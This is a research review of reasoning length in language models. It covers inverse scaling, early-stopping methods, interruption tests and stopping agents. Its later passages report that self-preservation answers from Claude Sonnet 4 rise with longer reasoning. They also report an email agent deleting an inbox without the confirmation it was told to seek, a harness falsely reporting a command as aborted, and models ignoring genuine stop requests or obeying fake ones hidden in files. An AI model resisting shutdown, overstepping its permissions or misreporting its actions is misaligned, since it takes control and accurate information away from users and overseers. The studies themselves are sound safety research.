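Gema and colleagues gave models trivial counting questions that contained distractions. In one, the model has an apple and an orange, a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are two particular varieties, and the model is asked how many fruits it has. With little or no reasoning, all the models were almost always right. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, or to about 80% when the distractions were snippets of Python code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30% in the natural version of the test when the question contained five numerical distractions. In their chains of thought, models were distracted at first, considered the simple answer, then went back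 to the distractions.

These distractions mostly didn't affect OpenAI's o3, but it struggled with trivial questions that looked like well-known paradoxes. One gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are (one). Adding irrelevant details to these questions made o3 more accurate, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise and o3 answered the actual question.

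In the regression task, models predicted students' grades from data about their lives. In the real data, grades correlate most strongly with hours of study (0.73). Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours at first, but as it reasoned longer, its predictions depended more on sleep and stress and became less accurate. Other models gave mixed results, and one, Qwen3-32B, improved in the controlled version. Showing the models examples of 8 or 16 other students with their grades largely removed the problem.

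The deduction task used logic puzzles in which the model had to place several people and their attributes on a grid to fit every clue. Even the largest grid needs only about 6,400 tokens without false starts, and the limit was 16,000. In the natural version, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer for Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1. The models worked through the clues systematically in their shortest answers, but in their longest they tested one arrangement after another and second-guessed deductions they had already made.

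Finally, Gema and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about AI risk from earlier research. In one, the model is told that its developers have built a better assistant and will unplug it, and is asked whether it is okay with that. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. Without reasoning, it tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation, but with a large reasoning budget it often described a reluctance to stop existing or to stop helping people, while questioning whether this preference was real or simulated.

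This is weak evidence that longer reasoning makes models resist shutdown. The questions measure what a model writes about an imagined shutdown, which may differ from what it would do. Acceptance of shutdown rose slightly with longer reasoning for o3, from 72% to 76%, and hardly changed for R1. Most of the other safety tests showed flat or erratic trends, and Gema and colleagues focused on this one because its pattern was clear. Still, the change in Claude Sonnet 4 shows that testing a model only with short reasoning can miss some of what it will say.

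### Objections and newer tests

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* suggested that confusion might cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answers. This is a serious problem for the natural version of the experiment, because the longest of five answers may well be the one in which the model was confused. It matters much less in the controlled version, where the experimenters set the reasoning budget, so confusion could not influence it.

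On the logic puzzles, longer answers were less accurate when the models set their own length, but asking for more reasoning raised accuracy overall for Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini. Confusion probably explains much of the decline when the models set their own length. On the counting questions, Claude Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning in both versions of the test, so the extra reasoning probably did cause errors there.

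The same caution applies to research that only compares the lengths of right and wrong answers. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with length, peaks and then declines, and that wrong answers are often longer than right ones. However, *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes cases in which a model had the right answer, then abandoned it for a longer, incorrect line of reasoning.

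Gema and colleagues say they chose tasks to show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Their results establish that the effect exists, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. The distractions in their tasks aren't entirely artificial, since a search tool can easily add irrelevant documents to a model's prompt.

The models are also out of date. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these tasks on models from 2026, but some newer tests are similar. Simple deduction has clearly improved. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found a peak error rate of about 1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning and for GPT-5-mini, even on the largest problems. Errors still accumulated as the chains got longer.

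*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on chains of statements that place one thing in front of or behind another. More reasoning let the model solve longer chains, but only up to a limit. Low effort raised accuracy by 20.6 points over no reasoning. Medium and high effort stayed nearly perfect up to a chain length of 1,024, where low effort had begun to give inconsistent answers to equivalent versions of a problem. At a length of 2,048, high effort still solved 94% of the problems in their original form but only 65% in an equivalent one.

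Small declines still occur. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested whether models can work out what context-dependent words refer to. Accuracy dipped when Claude Opus 4.6 went from high to max effort, when Gemini 3 Pro went from low to high, and when Gemini 3 Flash went from medium to high. For the first two models, all effort settings were within about 2.5 percentage points of each other, so their dips were much smaller than the drops on the counting questions. None of these tests repeats the questions about being switched off, so they don't show whether newer models would answer them as Claude Sonnet 4 did.

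### Whether reasoning can supply what is missing

Much of the difference between these results depends on whether the task includes all the information needed to solve it. A logic puzzle does, so a model may find the answer by reasoning further. A bug report often leaves out something the agent has to look up, such as the server setting that makes a login fail. The agent can't learn that setting by reasoning about the code, but it may find it by running one command.

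In Gema and colleagues' grade-prediction test, the prompt didn't specify how strongly sleep or study affected these particular students' grades, and longer reasoning only produced plausible guesses. When the prompt included a few real examples, the model had that information, and longer reasoning mostly stopped making the predictions worse.

Feedback had a similar effect in McFadyen and colleagues' tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, repeated attempts added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents could run code themselves, the same feedback raised the gain only from 12.7 to 16.0 points.

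*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models' judgement about long tasks. It groups the questions by whether the answer is already in the record of the work, can be inferred from it, depends on the next step, or depends on more work. The table shows the percentage that GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly.

| Where the answer comes from | Low effort | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record so far | 79.1 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
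| Inference from the record | 53.9 | 52.1 | 52.5 |
| The next step | 44.6 | 46.4 | 42.9 |
| More work | 20.3 | 21.7 | 23.2 |

Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference when the answer depended on work that nobody had done yet, and it didn't help with questions the model could answer by inference either. More reasoning can help when the prompt contains the necessary information, but a model may already have got all it can from that information at low effort.

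The counting questions included all the information needed to answer them, so missing information doesn't explain the results there either. The models could answer correctly right away, so further reasoning could only confirm the answer or replace it with a wrong one. Rules for stopping early are meant to prevent models from losing correct answers this way.

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent can't deduce the rules of an unfamiliar game before playing it, but after a few moves it can reason about what the results imply and which move to try next. Thinking harder between moves helped Astra because each move gave it new information to think about.

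An agent's inclination to keep reasoning doesn't reliably show whether more reasoning will help. In *The Tasteful Agent*, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna wrote the most reasoning on the questions that depended on more work, at every setting with reasoning turned on. They also got those questions wrong most often.

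## Stopping a language model's reasoning before each action

An agent shopping online may need hundreds of tokens of reasoning to compare two products and almost none to click "buy now". A fixed token limit is the same for both decisions. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) presents StreamStop, a system that sets the amount of reasoning separately for each action. A small model reads the large model's reasoning as it appears, and a trained component decides when there is enough to act on.

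### How StreamStop works

In the main experiments, the large model was Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. Before each action, it receives the task, the current page and its earlier actions, and starts to reason. After every 16 tokens, a model about one sixteenth its size processes the same material plus the reasoning so far. StreamStop uses the small model's internal representation of the text, a list of 2,048 numbers, rather than having it choose an action. A tiny network called the stop head receives this list, along with a few facts such as the number of tokens so far, and chooses "wait" or "stop".

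If it chooses "stop", the software ends the reasoning and the large model writes an action based on the unfinished text. This is budget forcing with a cutoff that varies from one decision to the next. The agent takes the action, observes the result and starts reasoning again from scratch.

The large model keeps generating while the reader works, and the reader usually finishes before the next 16 tokens arrive. Waiting for the reader typically took about 0.6% of the time per decision, although this required a second graphics processor. StreamStop also needs only the text of the reasoning, not the large model's internal states or token probabilities.

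### Training the stop head

Oh and Lee trained the stop head on examples of what the large model would have done at each possible stopping point. They first let the model reason to the end and recorded its action. They then cut that reasoning off at checkpoints every 16 tokens and had the model choose an action from each shortened version, without carrying it out. They labeled a checkpoint 1 if its action matched the one chosen after full reasoning, and 0 otherwise. They collected about 2.1 million such actions from three large models.

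They labelled the later checkpoints even after a match, because a model can switch to a different action and then switch back. In one example, the agent was looking for a women's hoodie in the color "cotton candy". It reasoned for 2,271 tokens and clicked on one hoodie to inspect it. StreamStop stopped after 224 tokens and got the same action. Two other methods stopped later, at 352 and 448 tokens, when the model was considering the next page of results, and the agent turned the page instead.

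The training objective rewards agreement and discounts delay. Stopping at checkpoint t earns γᵗ if the action matches and nothing if it doesn't, where γ is a number slightly below 1. If qₜ is the probability that the stop head first stops at checkpoint t, and yₜ is the label there, the expected reward for one decision is

J = Σ qₜ · γᵗ · yₜ, taken over all checkpoints t

The data include a label for every checkpoint, so the training program can calculate this sum exactly instead of sampling stopping points. Because the sum covers the whole chain, the stop head can learn to wait through a stretch where agreement doesn't improve, whereas a rule that looks only one step ahead would stop there.

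Suppose the probability of agreement is ρ₁ at checkpoint t₁ and ρ₂ at a later checkpoint t₂. Waiting pays if γ^(t₂) · ρ₂ is at least γ^(t₁) · ρ₁. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

(log ρ₂ − log ρ₁) / (t₂ − t₁) ≥ −log γ

So waiting is worthwhile only if log agreement rises by at least −log γ per checkpoint, which is about 0.01005 when γ = 0.99. If waiting would raise agreement from 0.80 to 0.90, log agreement would rise by log(0.90/0.80), or about 0.118. Dividing that by 0.01005 gives 11.7, so the rise justifies at most 11 more checkpoints, or 176 tokens. After 11 checkpoints the discounted value is 0.90 × 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.806, slightly more than the 0.80 for stopping now, and after 12 it is 0.798.

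The rule depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not their difference. A rise from 0.40 to 0.50 is also ten points, but it justifies up to 22 more checkpoints. The Othello programs subtracted a penalty for time. StreamStop instead multiplies by a discount, so the penalty for an extra checkpoint is smaller when the action is unlikely to match.

The stop head receives γ as an input, so a user can change the trade-off without retraining it. The rise from 0.80 to 0.90 justifies up to 5 checkpoints with γ = 0.98 and up to 23 with γ = 0.995. The same γ applies to every decision, regardless of the stakes.

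### Results in a simulated shop and a simulated laboratory

Oh and Lee tested StreamStop in two environments that stay the same while the agent reasons. In WebShop, the agent has 15 steps to find and buy a product that fully matches a request. In ScienceWorld, it has 40 steps to complete a scientific task by typing commands. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of reasoning tokens per task in brackets.

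| Method | WebShop, Qwen3.8-27B | WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano | ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | ScienceWorld, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 43.0% (5,945) | 34.5% (5,374) | 52.1% (45,380) | 47.1% (10,980) |
| No reasoning | 13.2% (0) | 18.3% (0) | 32.0% (0) | 39.9% (0) |
| StreamStop, γ = 0.99 | 42.8% (3,464) | 36.3% (3,263) | 49.2% (21,665) | 46.1% (8,977) |
| Largest fixed budget tested | 39.0% (3,348) | 31.5% (1,897) | 49.0% (14,628) | 45.4% (6,500) |
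| Stop when trial actions agree | 31.7% (2,082) | 36.2% (2,338) | 48.1% (17,868) | 44.6% (7,718) |
| Stop when the reader's uncertainty settles | 33.2% (2,369) | 29.5% (2,035) | 48.8% (15,095) | 49.2% (8,596) |

On WebShop with Qwen3.8-27B, StreamStop used 42% fewer reasoning tokens than full reasoning and succeeded almost equally often. The agent succeeded only 13.2% of the time without reasoning. A fixed budget of 928 tokens per decision used nearly the same total number of tokens as StreamStop and scored 3.8 points lower. Adapting the length of reasoning to each decision therefore probably helped, but much less than reasoning itself did.

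StreamStop did less well on ScienceWorld. With Qwen3.8-27B it cut reasoning by 52%, but a fixed budget of 576 tokens per decision cut it by 72% and scored 50.1%. The success rates of full reasoning and StreamStop each had a standard deviation of nearly five points between runs, so the small differences in success mean little, but the difference in tokens is large. In a separate test at equal reasoning length, StreamStop's actions on ScienceWorld matched those of full reasoning 91.6% of the time, against 90.9% for a fixed budget. This suggests that StreamStop did less well there because reading the reasoning gave its stop head little information beyond the token count. The gap was larger with Nemotron on WebShop, at 89.2% against 77.5%.

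Google doesn't expose Gemini's raw reasoning, so Oh and Lee turned reasoning off and had Gemini write out a plan as ordinary text. StreamStop chose where to cut each plan, which shortened the plans by 18%. The test saved no money because the software generated every plan in full before cutting it. To save money, a provider would have to stream the text and let users cancel it partway through.

### Agreeing with full reasoning is not the same as being right

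Oh and Lee trained the stop head to reproduce the action the large model would take after full reasoning. On WebShop, Qwen3.8-27B failed 57% of tasks with full reasoning, so a stop head that reproduced its actions perfectly would fail just as often. They trained it only on successful episodes, which removes many wrong actions, but an agent can still make a poor move on the way to a successful purchase.

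A better or equally good action also gets no credit under this label if it differs from the one chosen after full reasoning. Selecting a shoe's size before its color usually works as well as the reverse order, yet the two clicks count as a mismatch. Large gains in agreement may therefore barely improve task success. In the Gemini tests, StreamStop matched full reasoning 97.8% of the time, against 89.9% for a fixed budget of the same length. But its success rate was less than one point higher than the largest fixed budget's, and it used more tokens.

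Stopping early can also take the agent to pages that it never visited during training, where the stop head may be less reliable.

### Confidence, stability and internal states

Many other stopping rules interrupt the model now and then, ask for a trial answer and look for signs that the answer is final. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example from Qwen3-32B. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the model has to work out how old Allen will be in 10 years. The right answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and trial answers along the way were as follows:

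| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A stability rule stops the model's reasoning when successive trial answers agree. If the rule requires two matching answers, it stops here at 128 tokens with the wrong answer, 99, which is Allen's age now. If it requires three, it gets the right answer but saves only 36 tokens.

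A confidence rule such as DEER stops the reasoning when the model gives its trial answer a high enough probability. A related method, EAT, stops it when the entropy of the model's next-token predictions settles. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Both methods fail when the model is confident and wrong. Other methods, including Thought Calibration and TERMINATOR, train a classifier on the reasoning model's internal states. They need no trial answers, so each check takes little compute, but only someone running the model can read those states. A classifier trained on one kind of task also may not work on another.

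Dong and colleagues compared such rules with the simplest alternative, a fixed token budget for every question. They allowed each method to lose at most 5% of questions, counting a question as lost if full reasoning would have answered it correctly and the shortened reasoning didn't. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark they tested, a policy that could choose among four confidence and stability signals saved fewer tokens than the fixed budget. A signal that sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer can meet the 5% limit only with a strict threshold, which rarely stops reasoning early.

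LearnStop, a small classifier, worked better by combining the model's confidence, the stability of its answers, the number of tokens so far and the frequency of words such as "wait". With Qwen3-32B, it saved 50.6% of tokens on school arithmetic problems, against 33.6% for the fixed budget. On a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, it saved less than the fixed budget, 19.2% against 33.4%. Averaged over all 15 combinations, the savings were nearly the same, at 22.7% for LearnStop and 20.5% for the fixed budget.

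The fixed budget did well on the multiple-choice test partly because the models got many of the questions wrong even with full reasoning. Stopping early on those questions doesn't lower accuracy, and a fixed budget stops early whenever the reasoning runs long. Dong and colleagues accounted for this when training LearnStop by labelling a checkpoint as safe to stop at if the trial answer was right or if full reasoning would fail anyway. StreamStop's label, by contrast, rewards stopping on a wrong action only if full reasoning leads to that same wrong action.

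Two practical problems remain. Trial answers cost little if the server keeps the reasoning in memory, but some providers charge for rereading it each time. On mathematics, LearnStop lost its advantage over a fixed budget once a reread token cost about 3% to 8% as much as a newly generated one. When Dong and colleagues set a rule's threshold on one benchmark and used it on another, the rule exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 cases. Setting the threshold again on the new benchmark solved this.

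*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten stopping methods on five open-weight models, and no method was consistently best. The table gives results for one model, gpt-oss-20b, on mathematics and science. The efficiency score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the method used as many tokens as a stopping rule with perfect hindsight would.

| Signal | Method | Accuracy | Efficiency |
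|---|---|---|---|
| None, full reasoning | | 82.4% | |
| None, no reasoning | | 38.1% | |
| Confidence in a trial answer | DEER | 77.3% | 0.38 |
| Stability of trial answers | Answer Convergence | 74.1% | 0.29 |
| Repetitive reasoning, then a stable trial answer | PUMA | 79.9% | 0.28 |
| Internal states | Thought Calibration | 66.1% | 0.22 |

Nguyen and colleagues retrained Thought Calibration themselves, so its original developers might have got better results from it. When they sorted the failures of two models, gpt-oss-20b and the small Qwen3.5-4B, by cause, they found that most methods failed mainly by stopping too soon. On factual questions, some methods did worse than answering immediately without reasoning. With Qwen3.5-4B, DEER scored 46.5%, while answering immediately scored 52.4%.

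Reasoning for longer can also lead a model away from a correct answer. After gpt-oss-20b had reached a correct answer partway through a difficult science question, about 13% of its later trial answers were wrong, compared with below 4% on three mathematics benchmarks.

When the software cut off Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning early, the model kept reasoning inside its answer in nearly half of cases. When an early answer was correct, an AI judge usually found that the shortened reasoning supported it less well than full reasoning did. This is a drawback for an agent whose actions someone will review, even if the action is right.

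### How much perfect stopping could gain

In *ThinkBrake*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) estimated how much accuracy models lose by reasoning past a correct answer. At the end of every sentence, they inserted the marker that closes the reasoning and let the model answer from that point. They then used the known correct answer to pick the best stopping point for each question. An earlier workshop version of *ThinkBrake* applied this test to small models on a benchmark where a model must call the right software tool with the right inputs. Average accuracy rose from 85.8% to 94.2%, and the models used 80% to 94% fewer tokens.

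The 94.2% is an upper limit, because finding the best stopping point required the correct answer, which an agent still reasoning about a question doesn't have. The figure may even be higher than any real stopping rule could reach, since a question counts as solved if the model is right at any of many points, even by luck. Suppose a model made an independent guess after each of ten sentences, with a 30% chance of being right each time. It would score 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, on this test, but no stopping rule that lacked the answer could score more than 30%.

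The practical method that Song and colleagues propose, also called ThinkBrake, doesn't need the answer. At the end of each sentence it compares the probability of the closing marker with that of the most likely other token, and stops if

log(p_top / p_close) ≤ τ

At its usual setting of τ = 0.1, ThinkBrake ends the reasoning only when the closing marker is at least 90% as probable as the top alternative. The model is then close to stopping by itself.

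The gains in tool use were much smaller than the ceiling. The best result came from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, whose average accuracy rose from 84.3% to 86.6% with 23% fewer reasoning tokens. One other model improved slightly, and the remaining four lost 0.4 to 4.7 points while using 7% to 14% fewer tokens. On the hardest mathematics problems, ThinkBrake stopped later on average than the ideal point, so Song and colleagues attribute its errors there to reasoning that went wrong after the model had found the answer.

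### Whether models already know when to stop

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that reasoning models do implicitly know when to stop, and that the usual way of generating text hides this. In more than half of the correct solutions they examined on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the answer appeared before the last step. One model reached the answer after 500 tokens and then generated another 452.

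Ordinary generation draws one token at a time and never compares whole chains of reasoning. Huang and colleagues instead had the software develop several chains at once and keep those with the highest average log-probability per token,

Φ = (1/k) · Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), taken over the k tokens so far

With four chains, a seven-billion-parameter model solved 92% of a sample of 100 problems using about 2,200 reasoning tokens each, compared with 84% and about 3,100 tokens for ordinary sampling. When a chain that the search had kept reached the closing marker, that continuation ranked first among the candidates. Choosing which chains to keep by the probability of their latest token alone shortened them further but lowered accuracy to 79%, so the benefit came from judging the whole chain, not from brevity.

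Their method, SAGE, does the same search with whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. The search finds a different chain from the one the model would have written. It shows that the model gives high probability to short, correct solutions, but not that a model halfway through a long chain can tell that it has finished, which an agent must do to stop and act. The search also uses extra computation on chains that it then discards.

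Training can remove the need for this extra search. For each practice problem, Huang and colleagues generated two of the eight attempts with SAGE and the other six normally, then used reinforcement learning as usual. Without any search, the trained seven-billion-parameter model averaged 2,141 tokens per response on the 500 problems, down from 3,871, and its accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.0%. The same training without SAGE gave 92.0% accuracy and an average of 3,219 tokens. AdaptThink, which trains a model to skip reasoning on easy problems, cut the average to 2,199 tokens but lowered accuracy to 88.9%. All these tests used mathematics problems, so they don't show whether the method would help an agent that can get new information by acting.

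### Training a model to reason only when it pays

Another approach is to penalize longer reasoning during training. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) trained models with the value-of-computation reward introduced earlier, which is the gain in the log-probability of the correct answer minus a fixed penalty for each token.

Training runs for five rounds. In each round, the model writes four chains of thought for each question, and the program calculates a reward for each chain. The program keeps the chains that score above the average for their question, then trains the original model to imitate them. The improved model writes the chains for the next round.

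The probability of answering correctly without reasoning is the same for all four chains for a question, so it cancels out when they are compared. Only the probability of the correct answer after reasoning and the length of the chain affect the ranking. De Sabbata and colleagues set the penalty at 0.1 per token, so making the correct answer one and a half times as probable offsets log(1.5)/0.1, or about four, extra tokens. The shortest chains score highest on an easy question, where every chain leads to the right answer, but a longer chain can score highest on a hard question if the shorter ones leave the correct answer very improbable.

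They compared the method with STaR, which trains a model in a similar way on chains that reach the right answer, whatever their length. The accuracies below are rescaled and averaged over several question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Prompting with examples | 34.8% | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | Value-of-computation reward | 50.1% | 171 |
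| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting with examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Value-of-computation reward | 63.5% | 146 |

The new reward cut token use by 23% to 32% compared with STaR and by 35% to 42% compared with prompting, with no loss of accuracy. The smaller model's chains of reasoning were up to 50% shorter on questions it could answer without reasoning than on the rest.

These were small models from 2024 whose chains ran to a few hundred tokens, far shorter than those of current reasoning models. The reward also requires a known correct answer during training. An agent often has no single correct next action, and an action's value may become clear only many steps later.

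Other researchers have since applied metareasoning to whole agents. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly decides which piece of work is worth doing next. On four benchmarks and with three frontier models, this agent beat an otherwise similar one without this step in every comparison at the main budgets. It also used more of its budget, because it kept finding useful work where the other agent's results often levelled off.

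## Interrupting a reasoning model partway through

StreamStop chooses where to cut off a chain of thought, but a user who loses patience or notices a mistake in the request can interrupt at any point. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to such interruptions in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, which they first posted in October 2025 and published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

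### How the test works

Wu and colleagues had each model solve a problem without interruption and recorded its full chain of thought. They then cut the chain at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted an interrupt and let the model continue from the shortened text. For each cut point, they measured how often the final answer was right and how many tokens the model wrote after the cut.

| Interrupt | What the software inserts | What the model may still do |
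|---|---|---|
| Hard | The marker that ends the reasoning, sometimes followed by the start of an answer box or code block | Answer |
| Soft | A sentence in the model's voice, noting that the user wants an answer as soon as possible | Reason briefly, then answer |
| Update | A correction to the task | Reason for as long as it needs, then answer |

The main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. Their weights are public, so the researchers could edit the reasoning directly. The mathematics tests, from easiest to hardest, were GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 and the AIME competition. The coding test was LiveCodeBench, where GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on an average problem, so a user might well want to interrupt it.

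### Reasoning that moves into the answer

Earlier hard interrupts generally give lower accuracy, as they should with an anytime algorithm. According to the web page for UC Berkeley's *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, accuracy didn't drop much even at the halfway point if the software only closed the reasoning section. A few late interrupts on coding problems gave slightly better results than no interrupt. On AIME, accuracy fell most on problems that normally took a moderate amount of reasoning. It hardly fell on the quickest ones, and the models got most of the longest ones wrong even without an interrupt.

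Much of this resilience came from reasoning the models did after being interrupted. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, an early hard interrupt often made the answer longer, sometimes ten times as long as an answer after full reasoning. Wu and colleagues call this "reasoning leakage". Because the models still needed this extra reasoning, they were only partly anytime algorithms.

In mathematics, starting the answer box for the model left less room for leakage. Answers became shorter, and accuracy dropped sharply. In coding it made little difference, because the models reasoned in their programs' comments. One program had to find the roads whose closure would lengthen the shortest route between two towns. It contains dozens of lines of comments, including "So I'm stuck again". Its final test only rearranges the previous one, so the program flags any road on a shortest route, even if an equally short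 route avoids it.

A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. In one problem, Chris is 4, Ben is twice as old as Chris, and Caroline is three times as old as Ben. When forced to answer at once, the model gave Caroline's age as 12. It then worked through the steps and gave a second answer, 24, which is correct. Software that reads only the first answer would have used the wrong one.

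A model may therefore keep reasoning after its reasoning section is closed, as Nguyen and colleagues also found when they tested automatic stopping rules. Limiting the wait and the bill requires a cap on all output, not just on that section.

### Abandoning the reasoning when hurried

After a soft interrupt, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS usually finished sooner, while Magistral changed little. On the easier mathematics tests, accuracy stayed close to that of full reasoning. When asked to hurry near the end of their reasoning, some models used more tokens processing the request than they would have needed to finish.

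On AIME and LiveCodeBench, accuracy fell by up to 30%. The main cause was what Wu and colleagues call panic, in which the model ends its reasoning almost immediately instead of shortening it. They counted a case as panic if the model used less than 1% of its remaining space before it stopped reasoning. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B did this.

| Test | Cut at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
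| AIME | 27.2% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 11.1% | 4.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

At the 30% cut, panic explained over 90% of the new errors. Elsewhere in the paper, Wu and colleagues attribute up to 80% of the lost accuracy to it. Panic was more common in the larger GPT-OSS model, occurring in 52.8% of cases for the 120B version and about 31% for the 20B version.

In one AIME problem, Jen picks four numbers from ten and a lottery draws four. The model has to find the probability that she matched all four, given that she matched at least two. Before the interrupt, GPT-OSS had worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize, so the probability is 1/115. When hurried, it wrote that it had everything it needed, set out a solution with headings and formulas, and divided 1/210 by 115/210, mistakenly getting 1/105. The layout gives no sign that the model rushed. Because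 the harness triggered the interrupt, it can attach a warning that the answer itself may not contain.

### Corrections that arrive too late

To test how models handle updates, Wu and colleagues altered existing problems and then corrected them partway through the reasoning. GPT-5 drafted the changes, and the researchers checked every one. In one problem, the model starts by looking for the smallest perimeter of a triangle with two sides of length 10 and a third side of prime length. The answer is 22. The update changes the two sides to 8, the third to any whole number, and the goal to the largest perimeter, so the answer becomes 31. A model that ignores the update will get the problem wrong. The collection contains 1,401 such problems.

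Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late, after the model had written most of its reasoning about the wrong problem. At the 30% cut, roughly 80% of the errors involved what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model questions the update and returns to the original task. In one case, the user corrected a range of scores from 0–y to 1–y, and the model objected that the range in the problem started at 0, even though the system prompt included an instruction to expect and use updates. Self-doubt was more common in mathematics than in coding, and GPT-OSS showed very little of it.

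GPT-5 identified these cases of self-doubt, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 50, so the exact share is uncertain, but self-doubt was clearly common.

After the update, the software added a few sentences to the prompt in the model's own voice, stating that the model had verified that the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench, though Qwen3's coding remained fragile. In the best cases, models kept about 95% of the accuracy they had without an interruption. Continuing usually took fewer tokens than starting again.

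The inserted sentences say that the model has verified the source, but it hasn't. A forged update with the same wording would presumably be just as convincing, so this fix is safe only if the software correctly identifies the sender. Training may be a better remedy. Unlike Schneider and colleagues, Wu and colleagues did not train their models to use information that arrives during reasoning.

These results come from problems that take a single reply and from one clean interruption at a time. The models are mostly small and date from 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't let outsiders edit their models' reasoning, so to test a closed model, Wu and colleagues turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write out its thinking in an ordinary answer. All three failures appeared, but the model performed far below its normal level, so this is weak evidence about how closed models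 handle interruptions to their real reasoning.

### Stopping an agent that has begun to act

Interrupting a model that is only writing an answer stops everything, but an agent may already have started a command that is changing files or accounts. That command is a separate program and can keep running after the interruption. Joshi (2026) tested this in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* by pressing Ctrl-C while an agent in Joshi's own harness was running a 30-second command. In all three attempts, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished making its change.

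The false report is itself a problem, because the model will plan its next step as if the change had never happened. If the command was a payment, it may well pay again. Joshi argues that after a stop, the harness should start no new tools, send the model no new requests, withdraw any open requests for the user's approval, and tell the model only what is true. It should check for a stop before every tool call, because checking only once per step can let a tool start after the stop. To end a running command, it must kill the command's whole group of processes, which may leave the work half done. Joshi's tests cover only one harness, but the problem can arise wherever commands run as separate programs.

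A harness may hold a user's message until the current work is finished, or deliver it before the agent's next step. A "stop" message can therefore arrive after the action it was meant to prevent, unless the harness treats it as a special command that bypasses the queue.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, lost control of an agent that was sorting her email. It ran on OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own computers, and had worked well for weeks in a test inbox. Yue had told it to confirm before acting, but in her real inbox it began deleting messages in bulk. She wrote in a post that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete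 emails.

According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction when the software condensed the conversation into a summary to save space. Joshi's remedy is to reload standing rules from their original source after every summary. Having the harness block deletions until the user approves them would be more secure, because it wouldn't depend on what the model remembers.

### When stopping depends on the model

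A stop request sent to a model as text works only if the model complies. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models by inserting such requests into recorded agent sessions. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on the software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers, and 3.6% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.

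Without the signature check, models ignored genuine requests more often. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. The right response to these was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Ignored genuine stop, with signature check | Ignored genuine stop, without | Obeyed fake stop, without |
|---|---|---|---|
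| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
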